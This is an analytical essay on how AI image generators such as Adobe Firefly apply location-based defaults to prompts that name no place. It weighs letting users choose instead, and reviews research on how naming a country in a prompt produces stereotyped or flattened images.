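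After choosing a country, developers still have to choose which of its statistics to use. According to Marketplace's *Solutions to AI image bias raise their own ethical questions* (2023), about 14 percent of Firefly's American doctors would be Black if they matched the general population, but only 6 percent of real American doctors are. In a grid of four pictures, the chance of at least one Black doctor would be 45 percent with the first figure and 22 percent with the second.

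Finally, users need a way to override the default. If the prompt already names a place or an ethnicity, the regional step should leave that detail alone, and the system must check for this before adding anything. Otherwise, when a user in Tokyo asks for "a Peruvian wedding", the image model could receive a prompt that mentions both Peru and Japan.

### What Adobe has said about Firefly

Adobe has used a localized default in Firefly since at least October 2023, when Alexandru Costin, its vice president of generative AI, demonstrated the tool to Marketplace. Firefly assigned any person it drew a random skin tone, weighted by estimates of how skin tones are distributed in the user's country. The same approach gave it a good chance of drawing a woman for "a 1960s Supreme Court justice", although no woman served on the court until the 1980s. Costin said the approach had pros and cons.

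Later that month, in another thread on the forum, *generating incorrect nationalities* (2024), a user from India wrote that prompts such as "woman" kept producing Indians even though they named no place. An Adobe employee replied on October 24 that Firefly used the location in a user's profile to show people "with similar ethnicities to your region". Naming an ethnicity in the prompt would override this "region default". An employee gave another user the same explanation a week later.

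*Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*, an undated article by Adobe's design organization, describes two ways to use a region in debiasing. Debiasing can apply "country or cultural specifics" to prompts, and it can assign values to the distribution of race or skin tone in each region, so that a prompt like "woman" returns people representative of the place. The article presents this as a way to reduce stereotypes.

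*Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly* (Li, 2024), a set of slides by an Adobe engineering manager, lists "Customized debiasing strategies for different regions" under deployment. This suggests that Adobe adjusts for region when people use Firefly, in addition to whatever it does in training. The slides don't describe the strategies or report how well they work.

Adobe gives more detail to developers who build Firefly into their own software. Its glossary for them, *Terminology*, has an entry for "Locale Based Prompt Bias". According to the technical specification, *Firefly API*, a developer can send a code such as "en-US" with each request, and the prompt will be "biased to generate more relevant content for that region". If the developer sends no code, Firefly works out the locale from the user's profile and the browser's language setting. "Relevant content" is much broader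 than skin tone and could cover buildings, clothes and flags.

By August 2025 Adobe's description of the signal had changed. In *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*, itsf999 (2025), a user in Europe, complained that pictures of groups showed mostly people of colour. An Adobe employee answered that Firefly used the person's geolocation, or the VPN's location if they were on a VPN, which routes internet traffic through another place. Adobe may have switched from profiles to geolocation, or it may combine several signals and its staff may have simplified. Either way, the explanation doesn't fit the complaint well, because the user replied that they didn't use a VPN, or only connected through their own country when they did.

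These accounts also suggest another explanation for Albergotti's Firefly images of Black German soldiers in 1945. If Albergotti was working from the United States, Firefly may have applied American demographic proportions to a German scene. The error would then have come from a localized default that let the user's location override the location in the prompt.

Adobe's public documents don't confirm whether the default still operates in late 2026. Adobe's *Migrating to the Image5 Model*, a guide to one of its newer models, still lists the locale code as an optional field. Adobe's *Changelog* (2026) records no removal up to April 24, but it also omits the arrival of Image5, so it is too incomplete to prove much. The default was probably still in place in 2026, at least for developers, though Firefly's ordinary web users may see something different.

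### Cowherds, kimonos and flags

Users from many countries complained about Firefly's regional pictures. Many of the examples come from gino349578368ax4's (2024) thread *P: Regional bias in images*. Others come from the thread about stereotypes and from *P: Union Jack appearing in images* (2023), which began when someone kept getting British flags for no apparent reason.

| User's location | What the user wanted | What the user reported getting | Posted |
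|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | "People working together" | Dutch themes, such as tulips, windmills and flags | October 2023 |
| Turkey | "two people talking" | Traditional Arab clothes and a mosque | January 2024 |
| Switzerland | Stand-up comedians | Comedians dressed as cowherds | March 2024 |
| Peru | People, described in detail | Traditional or old-fashioned Peruvian dress | March 2024 |
| Japan | A white couple holding hands | An Asian couple in kimonos, with Mount Fuji | April 2024 |
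| Japan | Images in general | Clothes in the style of the Edo period | July 2024 |

The Swiss user, who lived in a city, said almost nobody dressed like that except on the national day. The Alps even appeared through the windows of corporate offices. In Finland, someone who asked for a United Nations flag got more Finnish flags, and listing Finland among the things to avoid didn't help.

The flags and mountains show that Firefly was localizing more than people's appearance. They closely resemble patchwork, the stray national emblems that Zhang and colleagues found when prompts named a country. Firefly may have been adding the name of the user's country, or something close to it, to prompts without showing the user. Adobe hasn't published the altered prompts, so this is only a plausible guess.

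These users reported that overrides often failed. Someone in Guatemala got people who looked indigenous whatever race the prompt specified. The Turkish user tried "two modern people talking in Izmir", a Turkish city, and again got Arab men in traditional clothes. When itsf999 added references to white skin, Firefly refused one of the prompts without giving a reason. Failed attempts also cost money, because Firefly charges credits for pictures. The user who kept getting Edo-period clothes complained of wasting many credits.

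Some of these failures may have other causes. In the thread about stereotypes, the volunteer in California couldn't get rid of headscarves with phrases such as "no hijab", but the headscarves disappeared after the volunteer logged out and back in, so earlier prompts may have been affecting later ones. Such phrases can also produce headscarves, because an image model may respond to the word "hijab" without applying the "no".

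A later complaint is even harder to interpret. In April 2026, a user in Canada reported asking Firefly for a culturally relevant image for Canada and getting nine Asian people out of ten (defaultgkxdz8mmrrmz, 2026, *Your Firefly AI image generator is only generating images of Asian people*). When the user then asked for no Asian people, Firefly drew only Asian people. Neither result reflects Canada's demographic mix. A volunteer noted that Firefly offers several models that behave differently, and the user didn't say which one made the pictures.

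Several Firefly users asked for a way to turn off the regional bias. One in Japan, who wanted a simple drawing of a woman surfing and found the result far too Japanese, proposed a "nationality bias" toggle that, when off, would make Firefly pick nationalities at random. Another suggested a slider for how strongly location should affect the picture. An Adobe employee in Singapore also reported, in *Bias in human images prompt* (2024), that Firefly defaulted to local ethnicity and had no option for a multi-ethnic group. Adobe already let developers set the locale code themselves, which gave them part of the control these users wanted, but the specification describes no value that turns the regional bias off.

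One passage in these threads, which appears nine times in *Regional bias in images* alone, says Adobe "basically had three choices": make everyone look the same, show people from many places in every image, or show people like those in the user's region. The passage comes from the forum's volunteer experts, one of whom signs posts as "not an Adobe employee", though a reader could easily mistake it for Adobe's own explanation. Adobe may have reasoned quite differently. The list also leaves out letting the user decide, although the same passage adds that a way to turn the behaviour off would be nice.

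The complaints are good evidence that Firefly's default followed location, since it would otherwise be a strange coincidence that Swiss users got cowherds and Dutch users got tulips. But they can't be used to reliably estimate how often the pictures went wrong. People who ask for a house and get an acceptable picture don't report it on a support forum, and nobody outside Adobe knows how many pictures Firefly made per complaint.

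There appears to be no published audit of how Firefly's pictures vary with location. The closest thing on the forum is an exchange between volunteers in California and Dubai. The Californian's pictures of "two people talking" showed people with dark hair who looked vaguely Hispanic. When both volunteers typed the same prompt for a young couple "in Dubai", they got similar pictures, as expected if naming a place overrides the default. With only a handful of pictures from each volunteer, the similarity could also be chance.

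### Choosing a country and drawing it badly

If Firefly gives a user in Switzerland a Swiss comedian dressed as a cowherd, there are two possible faults. Adobe may have been wrong to assume that the user wanted a Swiss comedian, or the assumption may have been fine and Firefly depicted one badly. Defenders of localized defaults can reply that the complaints establish only the bad depiction, which is a reason to improve the images of Switzerland rather than give Swiss users American images.

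Some of the complaints support this reply. The Swiss user wrote that making pictures regional was "one thing", but that the Switzerland in these pictures was found only in picture books. The user who got Edo-period clothes thought it made sense for most people in the pictures to be Japanese, but objected that nobody wears kimonos in daily life. A picture of an ordinary local street might have satisfied both users.

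Other users would have been unhappy with even a perfect local picture. The Peruvian user often worked for markets outside Peru. The Dutch user found the themes "a bit creepy" and said that living in the Netherlands didn't mean wanting such pictures. But any default will disappoint someone. Critics can't use a support forum to show that Adobe chose the wrong one, because they would need evidence that users who want something else outnumber those who want local pictures.

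Unflattering prompts raise a stronger objection to the choice of region. In *Biased Prompt Result* (2024), a user asked Firefly for the "world's scariest human" and got two pictures of mosques and two of people who seemed to be from the Middle East. A volunteer said that Firefly's results are "hyper-local". If that's right, the system applied the same rule that would have given this user a local doctor or a local bride. But the user sees only that a request for something frightening produced mosques. Better drawing wouldn't fix this, so a company with a localized default would need to switch it off for such prompts.

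The survey by Basu and colleagues supports localization more than the forum does. Adding a country's name to the prompt, the simplest way to localize a picture, raised ratings by about a point on average among participants who hadn't come to complain. This doesn't settle the matter, because participants rated how closely pictures resembled their surroundings, and someone can recognize a kimono or a mountain and still not want it in a picture of a business meeting.

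An audit could separate the two faults fairly cheaply. Adobe's developer interface accepts a locale code, so researchers could change the code without disguising their location. They could request "a stand-up comedian" with a Swiss code, then "a stand-up comedian in Switzerland" with an American one. Cowherds in both batches would suggest that the model draws Switzerland badly. If cowherds appeared only with the Swiss code, the fault would more likely be in how Adobe adds the region. Fifty pictures for each of 20 prompts in 30 locales would total 30,000. To test the choice of region itself, the researchers would also have to show Swiss users a well-drawn Swiss comedian and one from elsewhere, and ask which they had wanted.

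Adobe's *Building with everyone is just building better* describes a search of the company's stock-photo library for "Indian women at work" that returned generic, repetitive images. Adobe worked with FemLab, a research cooperative led by Indian women, on new labels that would make older women, disabled women and a wider range of jobs easier to find. The labels were for photo search, but Adobe's image generator, Firefly, trains on the company's stock images, so better labels could also improve the images it generates.

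TB Bardlavens, who leads the Adobe team responsible for this work, told Sulaiman (2025) in *Inside Adobe's mission to build more inclusive tech, with TB Bardlavens* that the aim was to represent people, objects, buildings and locations accurately. In India, the team started with working women and learned, for example, that factory work in cities tended to be competitive, while rural women valued working together. Bardlavens said that such work takes a lot of money and that Adobe was doing it "one region at a time".

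That pace is a problem for a localized default introduced everywhere at once. Under an American default, a user in Peru gets a clichéd Peru only after asking for Peru, but a localized default would produce it for every prompt that names no place, so poor depictions would do far more damage. A company could avoid this by waiting to switch on each country's default until people there had approved sample pictures. But the countries that models draw worst would wait longest, and their users would meanwhile keep getting the American-looking pictures that localization was supposed to replace.

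## The case for letting users choose

A person in Utrecht who types "a wedding" may be making a card for a cousin who lives nearby or a brochure for a hotel in Bali. The prompt and location are the same in both cases, and only the user knows which picture is right. Supporters of user choice conclude that the system should ask, or offer a setting. One person who complained about Firefly lived in Peru but often made pictures for other markets, which Adobe could not have learned from a profile or an IP address.

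Of the 100 invented users in Lagos who type "a house", 40 want a Nigerian house, 30 don't mind, 20 want an American one and 10 want one from another country. A Nigerian default suits the first two groups, or 70 users. If the system asks users which kind they want, it can suit all 100, provided it can draw what they ask for.

Asking users also spares the company from deciding what culture they belong to. A user who picks Ghana may be Ghanaian, have a Ghanaian client or just like the architecture, and the system works equally well in each case. If the picture is wrong, the user knows which choice to change. Firefly's users had to work out from the tulips and cowherds that their location was affecting the pictures.

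Companies can offer this choice in several ways, which differ in how much users have to do and how much data the company has to store.

| Design | What the user does | What the company has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Answers before seeing a picture | Nothing once the picture is finished |
| Varied grid | Picks one of several different pictures | Nothing |
| Region or appearance setting | Chooses once from a menu | The choice |
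| Written instruction | Writes a standing rule | The text of the rule |
| Taste profile | Rates many pictures | The ratings, or a profile computed from them |

### Asking before drawing

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes three prototypes built at Google DeepMind that ask the user questions before generating an image. One example is a plate of breakfast, which people from different cultures picture very differently.

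In each prototype, a language model turns the prompt into a "belief graph", which lists the things that might appear in the picture, their attributes and their relationships, with a probability for each possibility and an importance score for each item. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give American cuisine a 9 percent chance and a fork, which the prompt doesn't mention, a 35 percent chance. The user can edit the graph or answer a question, such as which cuisine to show. The language model then adds the new information to the prompt and builds a new graph.

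The prototypes differ in how they choose their questions. One uses a formula that multiplies an item's importance by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

score = importance × H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is zero when one option is certain and highest when all the options are equally likely. The formula can work poorly when a prompt names no place, because a system with a strong American default may give America such a high probability that it doesn't ask about the country. Suppose the graph gives an American wedding a probability of 95 percent and an Indian one 5 percent. The entropy is 0.29 (with logarithms to base 2). If the flowers could equally well be any of four colours, their entropy is 2. Even with an importance of 0.9 for the country and only 0.3 for the flowers, the scores are 0.26 and 0.6, so the system asks about the flowers. Designers could avoid this by always asking about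 the country when the prompt leaves it open and the picture would reveal it.

The other two prototypes let the language model write the question freely. One gives it the conversation so far and the belief graph. The other replaces the graph with four principles: don't ask for something the user has already explained, reduce uncertainty, stay relevant to the prompt and make the question easy to answer. The version without the graph did best on almost every automatic measure.

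To test the prototypes, Hahn and colleagues simulated users with a language model. The model had a detailed description of a target picture, gave the prototype a short prompt and answered questions for 15 turns. The researchers scored how well the final picture matched the description, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a set of everyday photographs, the best prototype scored 0.78, compared with 0.30 for a picture made from the short prompt alone. On 30 scenes chosen with designers in mind, the scores were 0.96 and 0.35. On a third set they were 0.66 and 0.37, less than the doubling claimed for all three sets in the paper's abstract. Real users would probably gain less, since they don't have a complete description to consult and may not want to answer 15 questions.

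Human raters also compared four pictures with each target, one from each of three prototypes and one from the short prompt alone. Depending on the set, they ranked a prototype's picture first for content in 79 to 87 percent of cases, not far above the 75 percent that random rankings would have produced. The results for style, 84 to 97 percent, are more convincing.

In a separate survey of 143 people who generated images at least once a month, 60 percent reported at least occasional frustration with wrong assumptions. Ninety-one percent thought clarifying questions could help, though about a third of those chose the mildest positive answer. They were judging a description of the feature, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would feel after being asked many questions. Raters also found problems, such as excessive length, with up to 14 percent of the prototypes' questions. The formula-based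 prototype once asked whether there would be a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one.

The published results support asking users questions in general, but they don't separate questions about country or culture from other questions, so they don't support any particular claim about how well asking would work for a prompt like "a wedding". Asking is useless when software sends the prompts, for instance to illustrate a thousand product pages overnight, because nobody is there to answer.

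### Picking from several pictures

A generator can also draw several different pictures and let the user pick. The image-generation company Midjourney offers something close to this on the chat platform Discord, where users get a grid of pictures and press one of four buttons to separate their favourite from the rest. A "variety" setting makes the results more diverse. Picking a picture is easier than describing one for someone who would recognize the right style of house but doesn't know its name.

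Images can vary without showing different places. Four pictures of church weddings can differ in lighting, season and camera angle and still give a user in Jaipur no suitable option. Choosing the countries at random doesn't help much either, because most users would rarely see their own. A company would do better to choose the four countries deliberately, for example the user's likely country and three that look very different from it. Labelling each picture with its country would also show users which word to add to their next prompt.

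A company should be careful about what it infers from a user's choice of image. Someone who chooses a Moroccan house may have liked the blue door, and if the company stores "prefers Morocco" after that one choice, it creates a default the user never set.

### Settings and saved instructions

Apple's Image Playground, an app that makes cartoon-like pictures, had users choose how a generic person should look. *Appearance*, a post by Snell on the technology site Six Colors, describes the feature as Apple released it in December 2024. The user opened a menu of people from their photo library, clicked "Appearance", and picked one of five skin tones and one of three collections of sample faces. One collection seemed to be mostly women, one mostly men and one a mixture. The app used these choices for later pictures unless the user edited them.

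The user's choice narrowed the default to a distribution of faces rather than a single face. Pictures from one collection still varied in age, gender and even racial group. Apple's custom emoji were stricter, since they all started from one template and skin tone.

The feature was also easy to miss. Snell had already published a complaint that the app couldn't draw generic people, and wrote the post to correct it. If a professional reviewer overlooks a setting, many ordinary users probably will too. Apple may since have dropped the appearance menu. *Create original images with Image Playground on Mac*, Apple's guide for macOS 27, explains how to add people from a photo library but doesn't mention the menu.

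According to the same guide, the app follows the photo if the written description doesn't match the person the user selected. That makes sense for a portrait of a friend, but a region setting should give way to any place named in the prompt. Some users found that Firefly's localized default did not do this.

Apple's menu covered people but not places. A similar menu for places would let the user pick Ghana once, and the prompt rewriter would then add Ghana to any prompt that didn't specify a country. Unlike a localized default, the setting would be visible to the user and would stay the same when they travelled. It would work badly for people who make pictures for several audiences, because they would have to remember to change it for each client.

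A saved written instruction can handle more complicated cases. A user could write, "Set everyday scenes in present-day Accra unless I name somewhere else, but use Lisbon for anything about the hotel." The system would store the sentence and give it to the rewriter with each prompt. The user can specify a city, period or income level that no menu would list, and rule out the clichés that a country's name tends to produce.

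Users who write their own instructions have to predict what will go wrong, and few would think to write "no national flags" before a flag had appeared on a roof. The rewriter also has to determine when an instruction applies, since someone who uses the Accra instruction may still want "a Roman market" to look Roman. It should also turn prohibitions into positive descriptions, because image models can miss the word "no".

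### Learning taste from ratings

Midjourney also learns from users' ratings. When it launched this feature, the company said that prompts leave many details undefined and that its algorithms had been filling the gaps with their own preferences. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature* reports that these generally reflected the combined preferences and biases of Midjourney's community. The old default was therefore a global one based on the taste of Midjourney's users. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney gets personalized models, v7 before summer, video by end of year*, David Holz, who runs the company, sees personalization as a change in the model's bias, not a style.

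Midjourney's *Personalization*, a help page written for version 6, describes how to build a profile. The user picks the better picture from each of a series of pairs. After enough choices, the user can apply the resulting profile to a single prompt or to all prompts. A number from 0 to 1,000, normally set to 100, controls how strongly the profile affects the picture.

The first version of Midjourney's profiles required at least 200 ratings or likes. A later announcement, *Profiles and Moodboards*, lowered the minimum to 40 and described profiles as fairly stable by 200, although 2,000 would still improve them. Users could also keep several named profiles and choose which to use by default, so someone could have one for each client. Profiles can last for years. Midjourney's *Using the Website* lists the main profile for version 7, which came out in April 2025, as compatible with version 8.2.

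A profile like this is only partly a user-chosen default, because the user rates pictures without knowingly choosing a country. Someone who keeps picking warm evening light could end up with more Mediterranean houses. If few of the pairs show houses, the ratings contain little information about what kind of house the user wants. The user sees the profile as a short code, which doesn't show whether the profile favours Greece.

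Moodboards, introduced in the same announcement, are closer to a real choice of place. The user uploads pictures to guide the model's output, so a designer could collect 20 photographs of ordinary houses in Accra. This takes effort, and the model may copy the photographs' colours more faithfully than the buildings, but the user still chooses which houses to include.

Shareable codes also weaken the argument for a global default that the same prompt should work the same way everywhere. A Midjourney user can add another person's code to a prompt and get pictures based on that person's profile. The teacher in Nairobi could print a code on the worksheet, and the class in Toronto would get kitchens drawn with the same preferences. Midjourney gives a moodboard a new code whenever its contents change, so users can specify the exact version.

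### How people used emoji skin tones

Emoji are a useful precedent for letting users choose. In 2015, the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital text, added five skin tones for emoji of people and hands but kept yellow as the default.

Many people used emoji skin tones when they became available. For *Self-Representation on Twitter Using Emoji Skin Color Modifiers*, Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2018) studied a sample of tweets from 2017. They found about 13 million emoji that could take a skin tone, and 42 percent had one. The researchers had workers compare the profile photos of 4,099 users with the five tones, and found that most users chose tones close to their own skin. Among people in the second-darkest group, 82 percent of tweets with a suitable emoji used a skin tone, compared with 52 percent in the lightest group.

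*Emoji Skin Tone Modifiers* (Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater, 2020) found that darker-skinned users in London, New York and Johannesburg changed the default yellow emoji more often than lighter-skinned users did. The comparison tested whether darker-skinned people changed it because they were usually a minority and wanted to mark a difference from those around them. If yellow simply meant an ordinary local person, light-skinned people in Johannesburg should have been especially likely to change it. The pattern across all three cities suggests instead that darker-skinned users saw yellow as light skin.

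A later experiment supports that reading. Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2021), in *Black or White but Never Neutral*, showed social media posts to 488 people in London, half Black and half white, and asked whether each author was Black or white. When a post had no emoji and its wording gave no clue, the guesses split about evenly. Adding a yellow emoji raised the share of "white" guesses by about 13 percentage points among white participants and 7 among Black participants.

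Robertson and colleagues offer two explanations. Yellow is visually closer to the light tones than to the dark ones, and people in Britain may also associate any default with the country's dominant group. The second would be a bigger problem for image generators, because people could come to associate even a house designed to suggest no particular place with a particular group. The researchers also couldn't tell whether yellow had seemed white before the other tones were added. Adding choices may change what the default means. If a menu has a "Nigerian" option beside an unlabelled one, Nigerians could conclude that the unlabelled one isn't for them.

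The comparison has limits because an emoji usually represents its sender, while a picture of a wedding often has nothing to do with the user's own life. In the 2020 study, people changed the tone of a given emoji from one use to the next less than 4 percent of the time. About two thirds of the 338 switches between tones that the researchers examined seemed to refer to other users. People also sometimes went back to yellow when addressing someone with a different skin tone. A saved setting seems to work well for pictures of the user, but users may need to choose again for pictures of other people.

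### Permission to guess

Google has taken a different approach in its Gemini app, which can fill gaps in a prompt with what it learns from a user's other Google products. *New ways to create personalized images in the Gemini app* (Sivaramakrishnan and Sharon, 2026) announced the feature in April for paying subscribers in the United States. Users can type "Design my dream house" and get a picture that reflects their tastes and lifestyle. In June, Google extended the feature to all eligible American users for free. *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* (Sharon, 2026) announced that change and lists Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search among the products the app can draw on.

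Google argues that people shouldn't have to explain themselves at length. Sivaramakrishnan and Sharon call finding the right prompt one of the biggest hurdles in image generation, and point out that a personal result used to require a long description and an uploaded photo. This is a serious argument because many people can't put their taste in houses into words, and no menu would capture it. Years of photos and searches are probably a better guide than an IP address, especially for someone who has moved abroad. Users also have to opt in and can disconnect their apps at any time.

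But a user who agrees to connect an app hasn't chosen what a house should look like. Someone may have connected Gmail to find flight confirmations, and have photos of a grandmother's house in Kerala, a lease in Phoenix and a search history full of Japanese joinery. Any of these three could influence the dream house. The user let Gemini look at the data but didn't decide which of the three should count, so this is inferred personalization, not a user-chosen default.

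Whether to personalize an image also depends on the prompt. "My dream house" asks for something personal, so it would be odd to ignore who the user is, but "a house" may be for a client or a school play. Google's announcement describes Gemini as grounding "every creation" in what the user cares about, which suggests that it may personalize both.

The user can tell Gemini what was wrong, pick a different reference photo or click a "Sources" button to see which photo it selected. These options come after the picture is made and help mostly when something looks wrong. A user who gets a plausible house in Arizona has little reason to wonder why it wasn't in Kerala.

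Google could show users the guess before generating the image. Gemini might propose "a tiled house like the ones in your Kerala photos" and let the user accept it or type something else. This would be much like the editable belief graph that Hahn and colleagues built, but with better starting probabilities. The user would still type only four words. Showing the guess will matter more as the guesses improve. *Visual Personalization Turing Test*, a 2026 paper, argues that personalization should capture cultural context as well as aesthetic preferences.

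### The menu and the first picture

Critics of user choice object that whoever writes the menu is already making a value choice. Apple, for example, decided that people should pick from five skin tones and three collections sorted roughly by gender. According to PhoneArena's *Hands on with Apple's new Image Playground app*, a trial version of the app rejected prompts with country flags or racial descriptors, so users could choose a skin tone but couldn't type an ethnicity.

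Other menus have similar gaps. The breakfast question in the DeepMind paper offered American, Indian, European and Chinese cuisine, which lists Europe as a single option alongside three countries and omits Africa. The darkest of Unicode's five skin tones hides fine details on most devices, and the 2020 emoji study suggests this is why people with the darkest skin often choose the next lighter tone.

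Defenders of user choice can reply that a menu's gaps are at least easy to see. Anyone who opens the breakfast menu can notice that Ethiopia is missing, while it took thousands of pictures to measure what Stable Diffusion leaves out. A text box, like the one in the DeepMind prototypes, also lets users type an answer that isn't on the list. Still, the listed options are easier to pick, so the company's choice of what to list will affect what people get.

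A harder problem is that the system may have to draw something before the user has chosen. Midjourney dealt with this in version 7 by making new users rate around 200 images first, according to Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model*. That may be acceptable to hobbyists who pay for a subscription, but someone who wants one picture of a house for a school newsletter would probably leave. Answering a single question or picking from a varied grid takes much less effort, though each adds a step to every picture.

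If the company offers an optional setting instead, it still has to choose a global or localized default for everyone who doesn't use the setting, and people rarely change defaults. In the Lagos example, an American default suits 50 of the 100 users: the 20 who want an American house and the 30 who don't mind. If ten of the other 50 use the setting to choose the house they want, the total rises to 60. A Nigerian default would suit 70 before anyone changed the setting.

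## Whether models can depict a place without stereotyping it

Under a localized default, someone in Lagos who types "a living room" gets the system's picture of a living room in Nigeria, as does a user who picks Nigeria from a menu. Both policies therefore depend on the system drawing "a living room in Nigeria" as well as it draws "a living room". A global default that picks countries at random depends on this too, because it would add a country to every prompt that doesn't name one.

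If naming Nigeria in a prompt produces a shabby room or a flag on the wall, these policies would give stereotyped images to people who never mentioned Nigeria. Firefly users in Switzerland and the Netherlands reported a similar problem, getting cowherds and tulips.

### What systems add when a prompt names a country

Urman and colleagues' audit of prompt revision provides the most direct evidence, because a company would most likely add a country at that step. The researchers wrote 280 everyday prompts about 14 areas of life, including housing, work, policing and holidays. They submitted each prompt in English with no country, then translated it and named a country, so that "a living room" became "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They repeated this for 31 pairs of a language and a country or territory, and collected the revised prompts from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT Image 1.5 and Google's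 Imagen 4. Cameroon was the only sub-Saharan African country included, so the audit didn't cover Nigeria.

To measure how much naming a country changed the revised prompt, the researchers used a markedness score. A model called a sentence encoder converts each revised prompt into a list of numbers, much as CLIP does with pictures. The score compares the list for the prompt with no country, u, with the list for the prompt that names one, v:

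markedness = 1 − cos(u, v)

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the encoder gives (1, 0) for the revised version of "a living room", (0.8, 0.6) for the American version and (0.6, 0.8) for the Finnish one. Each list is a vector of length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers. For the American room it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, which gives a markedness of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. For the Finnish room the cosine is 0.6 and the markedness is 0.4.

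The real averages were close to these invented scores. The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland had the highest markedness when the prompts were in Finnish, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind.

Language may explain some of this gap. The American and British prompts were in English, like the prompts that named no country, while the Finnish ones had to be translated. Random variation also raises every score, because a language model rarely writes the same paragraph twice.

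A model's depictions of a place are too narrow when the same few details appear whatever the picture is about. Urman and colleagues measured this with a flattening score, separate from markedness. High markedness isn't a fault in itself, because living rooms in Finland do differ from those elsewhere, and a system that scored zero for every country would fail to reflect what the user asked for.

The researchers first listed the words the system added when it revised each country's prompts, excluding the names of countries, cities and famous landmarks. A word counts as distinctive of a country if the system adds it often for that country and rarely for others. The flattening score is the average of two fractions, prevalence and spread. Prevalence is the share of a country's added vocabulary that is distinctive. Spread is the share of its prompts that contain at least one of its ten most distinctive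 words.

Suppose a system adds 500 different words to a country's prompts and 90 of them are distinctive, so prevalence is 0.18. If at least one of the top ten appears in 252 of the 280 prompts, spread is 0.90 and the flattening score is 0.54. Switzerland and Finland, which had the highest scores, roughly fit this pattern. Only 15 to 22 percent of their added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77 to 96 percent of prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania scored lowest on average.

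The ranking depends partly on how the researchers combined the two fractions. They chose an ordinary average to penalize lopsided scores, but it lets a high spread make up for a low prevalence. With a geometric mean, the square root of the product, the example would score 0.40 and fall behind a country with 0.45 on both. The score also counts regional labels such as "Nordic", which can be accurate without being clichés. Still, spread matters most for a default, because it shows whether snow turns up in images for prompts unrelated to winter.

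Countries often score differently on the two measures. Switzerland had moderate markedness and very high flattening, while some Arabic-speaking countries had high markedness and only moderate flattening. So naming a country in a prompt can change the output a great deal without narrowing it to a few images of that country.

The examples in the paper show what flattening looks like in practice:

| Prompt | System | Details added by revision |
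|---|---|---|
| A lawyer in Finland | GPT Image 1.5 | Snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif |
| A person doing sports in Egypt | DALL·E 3 | A run along the Nile, with pyramids behind |
| An opposition politician in Australia | DALL·E 3 | The Sydney Opera House and a koala |
| A person dressed for a party in Morocco | Imagen 4 | A gold-embroidered kaftan, tilework and lanterns |

Snow near a lawyer in Helsinki or a kaftan at a Moroccan party is plausible, but the koala is harder to justify. Distinctive words for Mexico included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus", and those for Saudi Arabia included "desert" and "thobe", a long robe. American prompts also had clichés, such as picket fences and baseball, but the systems applied them to fewer subjects.

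### Taking out the revision step

An image model might draw a koala even if the revised prompt hadn't added one, so Urman and colleagues tested whether the revisions changed the pictures. They gave original and revised prompts to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, two image models that have no revision step. The revisions came from GPT Image 1.5 and were for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English. Another model then described every picture, and the researchers counted how often particular details appeared.

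| Country | Word in the description | Image model | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "jack", as in Union Jack | Flux 2 Dev | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| United Kingdom | "decker", as in double-decker | SDXL Lightning | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia | "desert" | Flux 2 Dev | 0% | 14.3% |
| India | "kurta", a long shirt | Flux 2 Dev | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | "suburban" | Flux 2 Dev | 1.8% | 12.9% |
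| India | "unpaved" | SDXL Lightning | 6.7% | 0% |

The same image models made both sets of pictures with the same settings, so the revised wording must have caused these differences. Markedness rose for all four countries in Flux 2 Dev and, in SDXL Lightning, for all but India, where the change was too small to rule out chance. Flattening rose for every country in both models, by 34 and 52 percent for Britain in the two models and by 7 percent or less for the United States.

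Prompt revision accounts for only some of the stereotypes in the pictures of India. The image models drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. It also removed one cliché, the unpaved streets in SDXL Lightning's pictures.

Across the three commercial systems and all 31 pairings, an average of only 33 to 46 percent of the words most distinctive of a country's pictures were also among the most distinctive in its revised prompts. The rest may have come from the image model or from less prominent words in the prompt.

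The test also used one small language model for revision, and neither image model was the one that GPT Image 1.5 uses. Switzerland was the only non-English-speaking country the researchers tried. Revision introduced fondue and lederhosen there, although lederhosen are more typical of Bavaria and Austria.

This is fairly encouraging for localization, because a company could tell the rewriter to leave out national symbols unless they are relevant to the subject. Urman and colleagues leave open whether fixing prompt revision would be enough, and the image model's own tendencies suggest it wouldn't be.

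### Poor, worn and much alike

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured those habits in four open image models, FLUX.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers asked for ten everyday things, including houses, cars, stoves and dogs, in each of 16 countries, using plain prompts such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria". Each model made 250 pictures of each thing in each country, for a total of 160,000 across the four models.

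GeoDiv's socio-economic index has two parts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can interpret images, rated the affluence of each scene from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury) and the physical condition of the main object from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent). The two ratings can differ, as with a simple clay pot in perfect condition or an expensive sports car covered in dust.

Pictures for India, Nigeria and Colombia looked the poorest, averaging 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for condition, compared with 3.53 and 4.30 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The surroundings differed too. In pictures of cars, 77 percent of those for Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road, while 85 percent of those for the United States had a paved one. The gap between countries was smaller with FLUX.1 because it made almost everything look polished.

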